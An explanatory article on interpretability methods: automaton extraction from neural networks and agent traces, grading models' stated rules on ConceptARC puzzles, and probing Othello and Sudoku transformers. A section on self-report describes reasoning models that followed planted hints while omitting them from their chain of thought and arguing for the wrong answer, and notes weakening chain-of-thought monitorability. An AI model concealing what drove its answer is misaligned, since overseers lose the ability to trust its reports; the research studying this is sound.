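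Every counterexample that reaches L* is therefore a real disagreement with the network. The search ends when no conflicts remain or time runs out. Such a coarse start could make the program accept a tiny wrong automaton, so Weiss and colleagues supplied one accepted and one rejected string in advance and made the first split much finer than the rest. Even so, an absence of conflicts does not prove that the automaton is equivalent to the network. For one network trained on a five-state language, the search stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

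The membership queries require only the network's answers, but this form of equivalence query also requires its state vectors. An analyst who can reach a model only through an online service has to check equivalence by testing strings instead.

The method worked well on networks that had learned simple rules. It recovered the right automaton in under two seconds from each of seven networks trained on the Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over 0 and 1. In 36 of 54 further experiments, which used randomly generated languages whose automata had five or ten states, it recovered exactly the language that the network had trained on.

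### Mistakes behind perfect scores

Weiss and colleagues also trained two recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM, to recognise strings with balanced parentheses. The strings mixed the 26 letters with parentheses, and a string counted as balanced if every parenthesis had a match. Each network reached 100% accuracy on its training set of about 44,600 strings, with parentheses nested up to 11 deep.

No finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting, so L* could only approximate the rule. Each early hypothesis was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one level. For the GRU network, the search then found a deep nest of brackets with a letter v inside, which the network accepted even though the numbers of opening and closing brackets did not match. The next automaton no longer described balanced brackets to any depth. Weiss and colleagues concluded that the network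 had learned accidental features of its training data instead of the intended language.

They ran random sampling with the same 400-second limit and the same two starting strings, testing up to 1,000 strings of each length.

| | Search by regions | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples found, GRU | 10 | 2 |
| Nesting depth the automaton reached, GRU | 8 | 2 |
| Agreement with the network on its training set, GRU | 99.98% | 87.12% |
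| Nesting depth the automaton reached, LSTM | 8 | 3 |
| Agreement with the network on its training set, LSTM | 99.98% | 94.19% |

The random sampler never found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Nearly all random strings drawn from a 28-character alphabet are unbalanced in some obvious way, so even a crude automaton correctly rejects them. The chance that a random eight-character string consists of four nested pairs of brackets is about one in 378 billion.

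Other networks with perfect scores turned out worse. One LSTM network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, had 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds the search found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After 178 seconds L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance, and the run timed out on the next refinement. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one supplied at the start.

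Another network had to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order among letters. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed an automaton that was correct for the task and consistent with the network's perfect test score. An analyst who stopped there would have missed the network's error on "aca11", which the search found 85 seconds later. The network accepted this string although it contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. By the time limit, the automaton had grown to 118 states. The automaton for a network trained on simple lists in brackets grew to 441 states.

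### Why fast growth is a warning

The correct automaton for the digit task needs seven states: one for the start, one for each digit reached and one for strings that have already failed. L* never proposes an automaton with more states than the smallest one that matches its oracle, so an eighth state would have proved that the network was not computing the intended rule, even if the extraction timed out before finishing.

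The extra states also cannot be an artefact of the extraction, because L* separates two states only when the network has given different answers to actual strings. Other methods lack this property. Weiss and colleagues tried an older technique that splits the range of every number in the state vector in half before extraction starts. On networks trained on ten-state languages, it often produced more than 60,000 states and still had not finished after 1,000 seconds. Such a large count may reflect the splitting more than the network.

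Growth in the extracted automaton does not measure how often the network is wrong. Suppose a model correctly judges whether a string has an even number of 1s for up to twenty 1s, and outputs "no" for any string with more. An automaton needs 22 states to describe this model, yet the model makes no mistakes on strings shorter than 22 symbols. The 118-state automaton came from a network that had made no errors on 2,000 test strings.

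L* can also keep adding states when the network has learned the intended rule correctly. If a network had learned balanced brackets perfectly, L* would add states forever, but each hypothesis would be correct to one more level of nesting than the last, and a reader could see the pattern. Growth is a strong warning when a small automaton exists for the intended rule, or when successive hypotheses stop making sense.

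### Numbers, transformers and agents

L* adds a row for every possible next symbol, so it cannot handle a network whose inputs are real numbers. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead label the automaton's transitions with intervals, such as "any number from 0 to 10". Their program uses recorded runs of the network rather than making its own queries. It arranges the runs in a tree, where runs that begin alike share a path, and merges points that have the same answer and similar state vectors. In the corrected results, automata with one to four states matched the networks completely on the seven Tomita languages and on real-number versions of those languages.

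Those languages are tiny, though, and the analyst has to divide the numbers into classes beforehand. Merging can also produce an automaton that accepts sequences the network rejects. Since the method only uses recorded runs, it doesn't search for counterexamples that might expose such errors.

Transformers pose a different problem, because a language model outputs probabilities rather than "yes" or "no". Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, use automata whose transitions carry numbers. Multiplying the numbers along each path and adding up the paths gives the output for a string. They start from a transformer with one layer, where the attention step computes a weighted average over the tokens so far. A recurrent network can compute the same average with two running totals, one for the weighted values and one for the weights. (The weights depend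 on the latest token, so a network that reads the text in order would need separate totals for every token that could come last.)

They then build a table much like the one in L*, with beginnings as rows, continuations as columns and the model's numerical output in each cell. L* counts the distinct rows to get the number of states, but here that number is the table's rank, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others.

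The obstacle is the size of the table, which has a row and a column for every string up to some maximum length and so grows exponentially with that length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and strings of at most three tokens, the table would have about 125 trillion rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on a real transformer, and they argue that any attempt to capture a transformer's full distribution over realistic vocabularies will involve a similar trade-off.

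*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) avoids the vocabulary altogether by describing what AI agents do. An agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, and its trace is the record of those steps. The paper reduces each step to an activity such as "search", "edit" or "execute", which leaves between 6 and 42 symbols. L* does not apply, because nobody can ask whether the agent *would* produce a given sequence, and the traces contain only sequences that did occur. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no method can identify every possible rule from such positive examples alone.

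Cho and colleagues use a simpler automaton that remembers only the latest activity. On twelve datasets it had 7 to 43 states, and it followed at least 99.7% of the steps in held-out traces. The method always produces one state per activity plus a starting state, however complicated the behaviour, so the small size is not evidence that the agents follow a simple rule. On the eight datasets of real runs with known outcomes, the automaton rejected at least 99.9% of shuffled traces, so it does capture some of the order in which activities occur.

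The automaton also helps predict failure. On one customer-service dataset, a classifier that used features from the automaton ranked a failed run above a successful one 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For a software-engineering agent, the figure was 80% with the whole trace and 66% with only the first quarter.

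## Asking the model to state its rule

An analyst can ask a language model what rule it used, which was impossible with the recurrent networks of the last section. The reply is the model's stated rule, and getting it takes an extra line in the prompt and no access to the weights. The rule can also involve things that nobody has encoded as features or as symbols in an alphabet, such as one shape enclosing another.

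A stated rule needs the same two checks as any other extracted rule. Comparing it with the intended rule is fairly easy because a person can read both. Checking whether the model followed it is harder because the same network produced both the answer and the stated rule, so the statement isn't independent evidence of how the model reached the answer.

### Grid puzzles with an intended rule

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute collected stated rules on a large scale in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). They used ConceptARC, a puzzle set that Moskvichev and colleagues published in 2023. It is a simpler relative of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a well-known test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver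 has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC covers 16 concepts, such as "above and below", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 tasks.

The researchers tested three reasoning models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning models write out intermediate text before they answer. The researchers sent each task in a separate request and required the model to return both a rule and a finished grid. They presented the puzzles either as images or as text, with each cell written as a digit from 0 to 9 that stands for a colour. Some settings also let the model write and run Python code. Unless noted otherwise, the results below come from the setting with code and a medium amount of reasoning.

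For comparison, the group used unpublished answers from the people in the 2023 study. They saw the puzzles as images and drew their grids in an editor, and the study collected their descriptions of the rules only when the grid was correct.

Graders compared every rule with the one the puzzle's designers had written down, and gave it one of three labels:

- *Correct-intended*: the rule captures the idea the designers had in mind.
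- *Correct-unintended*: the rule fits all the demonstrations but rests on some other pattern.
- *Incorrect*: the rule fails on the demonstrations.

"Correct" in these labels means only that the rule fits the demonstrations, so a correct-unintended rule can still give the wrong grid on the test. This happened in a puzzle where the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two, which fits the demonstrations but gave the wrong grid. Claude stated the intended rule. o3's rule was to delete every object of the smallest size, which the graders marked incorrect because it did not fit all the demonstrations.

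### The middle colour

In another puzzle, the answer is a single cell with the colour from the middle of the input. One person wrote, "Select the colour that is in the middle of the input." o3 described the same rule in programming terms, as the middle element of a list.

Claude gave a different rule, which returns the second smallest of the values that occur least often, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fits the demonstrations and gave the right grid. Gemini gave a very similar rule and also got the grid right.

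A few invented rows show how the two rules can agree.

| Row | Middle value | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 4 7 4 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 4 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 2 8 | 2 | 5 |

In the first and third rows, every value occurs once, so Claude's rule returns the second smallest of the three, which happens to be in the middle. In the second row, 7 is the only rare value. The rules give different answers on the last row because its middle value is also its smallest.

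When a row has three different colours, Claude's rule is right only if the middle number lies between the other two. If someone assigned the numbers to the colours at random, that would happen a third of the time. Two such demonstrations would both fit by accident one time in nine. Accidental fits like this are not rare when a solver can try many candidate rules on two or three demonstrations.

Beger and colleagues describe such rules as different from the intended ones, not as wrong. Claude's rule is open to a stronger objection, though, because its answer can change when the colours are renumbered. The digits are arbitrary labels for colours, so renumbering them leaves the picture unchanged. Claude's rule is therefore not a rule about the picture, whatever the designer had in mind.

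### How often right grids came with other rules

These are the results for puzzles in text form. People, who only ever saw images, are in the last row.

| Solver | Right grids | Of these, intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
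| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Judged on its grids alone, o3 did slightly better than people. But it stated an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of the grids it got right, compared with about 7% for people.

The difference between an intended and an unintended rule appears to be more than a matter of taste, even though both fit the demonstrations. We can use the published percentages to calculate how often each kind of rule came with a correct grid.

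| Rule the model stated | o3 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 96% | 95% | 77% |
| Unintended | 55% | 54% | 36% |
| Incorrect | 35% | 16% | 24% |

o3's grid was nearly always right when it stated the intended rule, but only a little more than half the time when it stated an unintended one. Difficulty may explain some of this gap, since a hard puzzle could lead a model to both an odd rule and a wrong grid. Still, a grader's label helps predict how the model will do on a new grid in a way that checking the rule against the demonstrations cannot.

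Many unintended rules used the digits as numbers. In one puzzle, o3 picked out cells by the largest colour number, because the colour that was out of place happened to have the higher number in both demonstrations. Other rules replaced a shape with something easier to calculate. One puzzle in effect required finding the shape at the bottom of a stack, and Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box (the smallest rectangle that contains it). This rule works on the demonstrations and would also work on the puzzle's other test grids, so scoring answers to that puzzle would not show that the rule was unintended.

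Some rules were lists of separate cases, one for each demonstration. In one puzzle, the only plausible answers were a line at the top or a line on the right, so a model that had not worked out the rule would still be right about half the time.

The problem was worst in puzzles that depended on depth. In the text version, an average of about 30% of the model rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended across the 16 concepts, compared with 71% for "top and bottom in 3D".

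### How good the human comparison is

The 7% figure for people depends on how ungradable rules are counted. For nearly 19% of people's correct grids, the rule was missing, unclear or otherwise unusable. The figure is 7% if all of those people had the intended rule in mind, and 26%, almost the same as o3's, if none of them did. Excluding the unusable rules gives 9%. The 26% is implausible, since it would mean that everyone who wrote an unclear rule had also misunderstood the puzzle, but the gap between people and o3 could still be much smaller than the headline numbers suggest.

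A fairer overall score is the share of all tasks with both a correct grid and an intended rule. o3 scored 55%, and people scored between 54% and 68%, a range that reflects the same uncertainty.

People and models also worked from different material. People saw pictures, which have no colour numbers to sort, so they could not take the most tempting shortcut. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take some of the same shortcuts if given the digits, which nobody has tested. Their comparison of the words used in the rules needs the same caution. People's rules more often contained words like "shape" and "line", while models' rules more often contained words like "cell" and "value", which a solver given a table of values would naturally use.

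The 73% for people is a first-attempt score and shouldn't be read as a limit on what people can do. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 puzzles from the original ARC to 260 people and allowed three attempts at each, with feedback. A supervised group of 40 solved about 90%. An online group of 220 solved about 80%, although the analysis left out anyone who had solved ten or fewer.

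Ahn and colleagues also found that people who got a puzzle wrong often submitted the same wrong grid. This suggests that several people independently inferred the same unintended rule from the demonstrations. The ConceptARC data cannot show this in people, because the 2023 study did not collect rules for wrong grids. Among models, o3 gave an unintended rule with 52% of its wrong grids.

### Images: better rules than grids

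When the puzzles came as images, the models' scores collapsed, and the relation between rules and grids reversed.

| Image version | Right grids | Intended rules |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |

The shares of intended rules here are out of all 480 tasks. About half of o3's intended rules came with a wrong grid. Between text and images, o3's correct grids fell by 46 percentage points, while its intended rules fell by only about 17 points. Someone who looked only at grids would therefore wrongly conclude that o3 had lost most of its ability to find the pattern.

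The models mostly failed at reading and drawing the grids. They often got the size of the grid wrong, put objects slightly out of place or confused one colour's number with another's. Graders found such errors in 49% of o3's image tasks and 77% of Gemini's. Letting o3 run code raised its score on images from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because it could then use image-processing software to read the grid.

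In this case, the model states the right rule but gives the wrong answer. A developer who saw only the grids might train the model on more abstract puzzles, when it mainly needs better visual perception.

### How far to trust the grades

Grading a rule stated in ordinary language takes judgement. In the main study, one grader labelled each rule, a second reviewed the label, and the team discussed any disagreement. To measure reliability, four graders separately labelled 192 rules, and pairs of graders agreed on an average of 84.8% of them.

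Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected if the graders had assigned labels at random in the same proportions. The average kappa was 0.70, which implies that the graders would agree on roughly half the rules by chance. A kappa of 0.70 is conventionally considered substantial, but at that level any single label is open to argument, and a difference of two or three points between models means little.

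The wording of a rule can also reveal its source. A grader who reads "index ⌊n/2⌋" knows that no volunteer wrote the rule, and may then be quicker to call it unintended.

The models' rules also changed from one run to the next. The researchers ran 48 tasks three times on each model, in text form without code. The overall percentages hardly changed, but each model's rule got the same label in all three runs on only 54% to 56% of tasks. The grids from o3 were more consistent, with all three right or all three wrong on 81% of tasks. So on a fair number of tasks, o3 stated a different kind of rule between runs even though its grids were all right or all wrong. Disagreement among graders must account for some of the changes in label, but probably not all.

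An analyst who asks o3 for its rule only once therefore can't conclude that the answer is "the rule o3 uses for this puzzle." Beger and colleagues likewise treat their own examples as general patterns across responses, not as a model's fixed strategy for a puzzle.

### Whether the stated rule produced the grid

All this matters only if the rules models state are related to how they produce their grids. Beger and colleagues checked this by comparing each rule with its accompanying grid. When the tasks were presented as text, the rule and grid matched in 98.1% of o3's tasks, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's, excluding tasks with an unusable rule or grid. Match rates were also above 90% when the tasks were presented as images.

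When Claude's grid is correct, a match between the grid and its stated rule is only weak evidence that Claude used that rule. In the middle-colour puzzle, Claude's grid matches both its stated rule and the intended one, so we can't tell from the grid which rule Claude used.

A wrong grid that follows exactly from the stated rule is much better evidence, because few other rules would lead to the same mistake. About a quarter of o3's grids were wrong, but only 2% of all its grids failed to match their stated rules. Even if all the mismatched grids were wrong, around nine in ten of the wrong grids would still match. It is hard to see how that could happen if the rules were just plausible-sounding explanations generated after the grids.

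A match shows that the rule and the grid are consistent, but not that the rule came first. The requested format put the rule before the grid, so the model could draw on the rule's words as it wrote the grid. But a reasoning model has already produced a lot of intermediate text by then, and it may have settled the grid there by other means and only afterwards composed a rule to describe it. Showing that the rule caused the grid would take an experiment that changes the rule, or the activations behind it, and checks whether the grid changes.

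Beger and colleagues ran a small experiment on the shortcuts. Because they had seen so many rules that treated colour codes as numbers, they replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&" and gave the original ARC puzzles to a newer model, GPT-5.2. This should make no difference to a model that uses only the arrangement of colours. GPT-5.2 scored 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, but 63% and 67% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, its scores fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%.

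So GPT-5.2 depended on the digits in some way. It may have used numerical shortcuts, or it may just be better at reading grids of digits because it has seen more of them. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would distinguish the two explanations, because it keeps the familiar format and changes only the numerical order.

### When a model's account leaves out the cause

To check whether a model's account of itself is true, researchers need cases where they know from another source what drove the answer. Three lines of work have obtained such cases in different ways.

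One way to check a model's stated rule is to trace the calculation inside the network. Anthropic did this and found that Claude added 36 and 59 by two parallel paths, though it described carrying the 1. The schoolbook method is a correct rule for addition and gives the same answer, so Claude's account would pass a comparison with both the intended rule and the output. The researchers suggested that Claude had learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing the sums during training.

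Models' accounts aren't always wrong in this way. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) also examined chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. The researchers could distinguish cases where the model performed the steps it wrote from cases where it did not.

Another approach is to give the model a known reason to change its answer and see whether it reports that reason. In 2025 Anthropic gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, multiple-choice questions with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer or fake metadata that contained it. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers looked for a mention of the hint in the chain of thought. Averaged over all types of hint, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. When the prompt said that the model had gained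 unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

Brevity was not the explanation. The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it.

The researchers then trained Claude to make more use of its written reasoning on difficult mathematics and programming problems. The model mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a further experiment, they rewarded models for choosing the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote arguments for the wrong answer. For example, when the hint pointed to "fish" in a question about cancer risk, the model argued at length that fish was correct.

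That example shows how the ConceptARC check could fail. The argument supports fish and the answer is fish, so a grader who compared explanations with answers would count it as a success, even though the explanation omits the hint that caused the answer.

The 25% figure may not apply directly to grid puzzles. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, which reports these experiments, calls its scenarios somewhat contrived and notes that the models could answer the questions without any written reasoning. A commenter on the paper argued more strongly that using a hint takes so little thought that it can happen in a single pass through the network. On that view, a model with a long problem to solve must do more of its work in writing, where people can read it. Writing a plausible argument for fish is also much easier than writing a false rule that reproduces a large grid exactly.

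The third approach is to train a model to follow a known rule and then ask it to state that rule, and here the results favour self-report. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between things like flats or holidays according to randomly chosen weights, so that natural light might count for twice as much as quiet surroundings. Because the researchers knew the weights, they could check the models' descriptions of them, which were fairly accurate. Further training on such reports made the models more accurate, including for choices that the researchers had not trained them to make.

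These findings conflict less than they seem to. Plunkett and colleagues named particular factors and asked how much each one counted. In the hint experiments, the model had to mention the factor without being asked about it, and in the addition case it had to describe a series of internal steps. So a direct question about a named factor may get a more reliable reply than an open request for an explanation. This is a guess, since the studies differ in many other ways. A model trained to hide a factor might well deny using it when asked.

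### Newer models write out less

The argument that hard problems force a model to reason in writing has weakened during 2026. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Redwood Research tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 sets of questions. The researchers used prompts and fixed answer formats to stop the models from writing a chain of thought before answering. They scored each model by its time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. The best models reached about three minutes.

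*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* repeated the tests on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and put its time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model got nearly everything right and the test had few harder questions left. In the earlier study, the researchers had not expected a model to reach 30 minutes until the end of the decade. Without written reasoning, Astra also scored much higher on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which are in the same family of puzzles as ConceptARC.

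Anthropic has seen the same change in its own models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, point to better text prediction in base models and some changes in network design as causes.

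With o3 in 2025, a developer who had access to the chain of thought could see whether the stated rule also appeared there, and whether the model had tried and dropped others. If a model solves the puzzle before it writes anything, the stated rule is the only account in words, and a developer can compare it only with the model's behaviour and activations. The results on o3 can't show whether newer models' rules match their grids as closely or rely on the same shortcuts.

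### A procedure for collecting and grading stated rules

The following steps use what went well in the ConceptARC study and try to avoid its gaps.

1. **Write the intended rule down before collecting any answers, and apply it to every demonstration.** Beger and colleagues found that one ConceptARC puzzle has a misplaced cell in a demonstration. It barely affected their totals, but a grader could have marked a sound rule as incorrect because of it.

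2. **Ask for the rule and the answer in the same reply, one puzzle per request.** The prompt should ask for a rule that another person could apply to a new input without seeing the demonstrations. "Transform the grid to match the pattern" can't be graded. Keep the order of rule and answer the same throughout, since it may affect both.

3. **Ask several times.** If a model states an unintended rule in 30% of runs, three runs will miss it about a third of the time (0.7³ = 34%), and nine runs about 4% of the time. Record how often each kind of rule appears instead of choosing one as the model's rule.

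4. **Keep the rules that come with wrong answers.** They contain the intended rules that a model failed to apply, and the unintended rules that gave themselves away.

5. **Score format separately from content.** Without code, Claude's score on the text puzzles rises from 60.2% to 72.5% if right grids in the wrong layout count. A stray bracket tells an analyst nothing about the rule.

6. **Hide the source and the answer from the graders.** Two people should label each rule independently as intended, unintended, incorrect or unclear. A grader who knows that the grid was right may read a vague rule generously. Where people's and models' rules are being compared, someone can first rewrite all of them in the same plain style, though the rewriting must not repair them.

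7. **Report agreement between graders, and give a range for the unclear rules.** Calculate the result once as if every unclear rule were intended and once as if none were. If the conclusion changes between the two, the data cannot support it.

8. **Apply each stated rule to new inputs and compare the results with the model's answers.** Someone other than the model should do this, by hand or with a short program. Choose inputs on which the stated rule and the intended rule differ, such as the row 5 2 8 for the middle colour. If the model answers 2 there, it was not following the rule that Claude stated. If it answers 5, the stated rule has predicted a mistake, which is far stronger support than any number of right answers.

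9. **Ask about suspected causes by name, then change them.** After an open question, ask whether the colour numbers affected the answer. Then renumber the colours and run the puzzle again. If the model denied using the numbers and its answer changes in a way that follows their order, believe the change.

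## Reading and changing the model's internal state

When a model solves a puzzle without writing out its reasoning, the intermediate results exist only as activations. A transformer layer produces hundreds or thousands of these unlabeled numbers for every token. So the analyst starts by guessing what a solver would need to track, such as which digits are already in a row of a Sudoku, and tests whether the activations contain that information. Changing the activations can then show whether the model uses it.

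### What a probe measures

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen fact about an input from a model's activations. An analyst runs the trained model on several thousand inputs, saves the activations at one layer, and labels each input's activations with the correct value of that fact. The analyst then trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations, keeping the model's weights fixed, and tests it on new inputs.

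The usual choice is a linear probe. For a yes-or-no question, it computes

P(yes) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The product w · x is a weighted sum, like the one inside each unit of a network, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total, w · x + b, into a probability, which is above one half when the total is positive. Researchers often call w a direction, because the probability of a "yes" rises the further the activations lie along it.

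The faulty switch network, which answers "yes" only when exactly two of three switches are on, has two activations to probe.

| Switches on | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 1 | 0 |
| Three | 2 | 1 |

A probe that computes h₁ − 0.5 correctly classifies every input by whether at least two switches are on. No probe can distinguish "none" from "one", because the activations are identical. The most accurate probe for "switch A is on" predicts "yes" whenever h₁ is above zero, which is right for six of the eight inputs. The activations hold no separate record of switch A, so this 75% accuracy is better than guessing only because A is more likely to be on when more switches are on.

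A perfect score therefore shows that a weighted sum can extract the fact at that layer. A poor score may mean that the fact is missing, that the model stores it in a form no weighted sum can extract, or that the analyst asked about the wrong fact. An intermediate score may come from something related to the fact, as it does for switch A.

### Control tasks

A powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself, even if the model hasn't learned it. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019) trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed on this control task only by memorising each word's label. A probe's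 selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the larger one learned random labels almost as well, and even the linear probe memorised many of them. When selectivity (the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on random labels) is low, it is impossible to tell whether the probe has picked up spurious features, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Another useful check is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

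### The board inside an Othello model

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games of Othello, without showing it the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Linear probes of its internal state were wrong over 20% of the time about whether each square was black, white or empty, while probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7% (against about 26% on an untrained network). Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. That change alone raised the accuracy of linear probes to more than 99%.

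### Three questions about a Sudoku grid

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found a similar effect in Sudoku. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million puzzles. Each training text lists the clues, one token per filled cell, then a marker for the end of the clues, and then the moves of a solver program. A digit is a *candidate* for an empty cell if it does not yet appear in the cell's row, column or box. The solver tries three things in order:

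1. If a cell has exactly one candidate, fill it in. Such a cell is a *naked single*.
2. If a digit has only one possible cell in some row, column or box, put it there. This is a *hidden single*.
3. Otherwise, pick a cell with as few candidates as possible and guess. If the guess leads to a contradiction, go back and try another digit.

When several moves are equally good, the solver picks one at random. The trained model got 98.4% of cells right on 150,000 new puzzles and completely solved 97.5% of them.

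Kniazev and Fijalkow then probed the 576 activations at the end-of-clues marker, layer by layer, training on 5,120 puzzles and testing on 1,280 others.

| Question | Probes | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | About 80% |
| Is digit d a candidate for this cell? | 729 | 100%, in layers 4 to 6 |
| Is digit d present in this row, column or box? | 243 | 100%, from the middle layers on |

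The other two questions show that the model stores an exact record of something other than cell contents. An analyst who had asked only about cell contents would have concluded that it stores an imprecise representation of the board.

For a given cell and digit d, let r, c and b each be 1 if d appears in the cell's row, column and box respectively, and 0 otherwise. If the cell is empty, d is a candidate exactly when r + c + b = 0, so a weighted sum of facts about rows, columns and boxes is enough to find every candidate. Such a sum is not enough to identify the digit in a filled cell, because r + c + b = 3 both for that digit and for any other digit that appears in the cell's row, column and box.

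This may explain the 80%. Suppose a probe picks a digit with r + c + b = 3, choosing at random if there are several. In a puzzle with 24 clues, each of the other eight digits has roughly a 6% chance of also appearing in all three places, so the probe would be right about 80% of the time. This rough calculation suggests that the cell probes, like the probe for switch A, picked up related information.

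The failure on cells makes the perfect result for rows, columns and boxes more informative. "There is a 5 in row 1" is the sum of nine facts about single cells, so a model that stored each cell's contents in a readable form would also pass that test.

The directions of the probes also suggest that the candidate probes combine facts about rows, columns and boxes, although each one is about a single cell. Kniazev and Fijalkow compared the candidate probes of different cells for the same digit, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In layer 6, the similarity averaged about 0.33 for two cells that share only a row, a column or a box, about 0.65 for two that share a box and also a row or column, and about 0 for two that share none of these. If each cell's direction were the sum of one direction for its row, one for its column and one for its box,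 all unrelated and of equal length, the values would be exactly 1/3, 2/3 and 0.

Kniazev and Fijalkow report no control task and no comparison with an untrained network. Their results across layers partly make up for this, because the exact record does not appear until layer 4, even though the clues are also available to earlier layers. Probes trained at layer 4 also work without retraining on layers up to layer 7.

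The probes' exact accuracy fell towards zero later in the solution, as the grid filled up, because the threshold b suited a nearly empty board, where most digits are absent from most rows, but not a nearly full one. In the middle layers, the probes still ranked present digits above absent ones almost perfectly throughout, so the model's record of which digits were present was intact.

### Reading candidates without a probe

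Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, looked for candidate digits without training a probe, so their results could not come from a probe that had learned the task itself. They trained a transformer of the same size on the moves of a Sudoku solver that uses seven strategies and never guesses. Their model writes each move as three tokens, for the row, the column and the digit. The researchers could therefore add the row and column of any empty cell to the text and read the model's output scores for the next token, the digit.

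If the solver had k candidates for the cell, they took the k digits with the highest scores and measured the overlap:

overlap = (digits in both sets) / k

For example, if the solver has 2, 5 and 9 and the model's top three are 2, 5 and 7, the overlap is 2/3. Three digits picked at random would give 1/3 on average. The measured average was 93.2% with 35 cells filled and rose to 99.4% with 75 filled, counting only puzzles that the model solved correctly. (The paper's abstract calls this linear probing, but the text makes clear that the researchers did not train even a linear function.)

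This is good evidence that the model ranks candidates above other digits, including in cells it was not about to fill. It does not show that the model separates the two groups, because the researchers took k from the solver. When only six cells are left to fill, many have a single candidate, so the measure mostly checks whether the model's top digit is right. Kniazev and Fijalkow's probes had to predict the whole candidate set without being given its size. They could also detect facts about rows and boxes, which no output token expresses directly.

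### Why a readable fact may go unused

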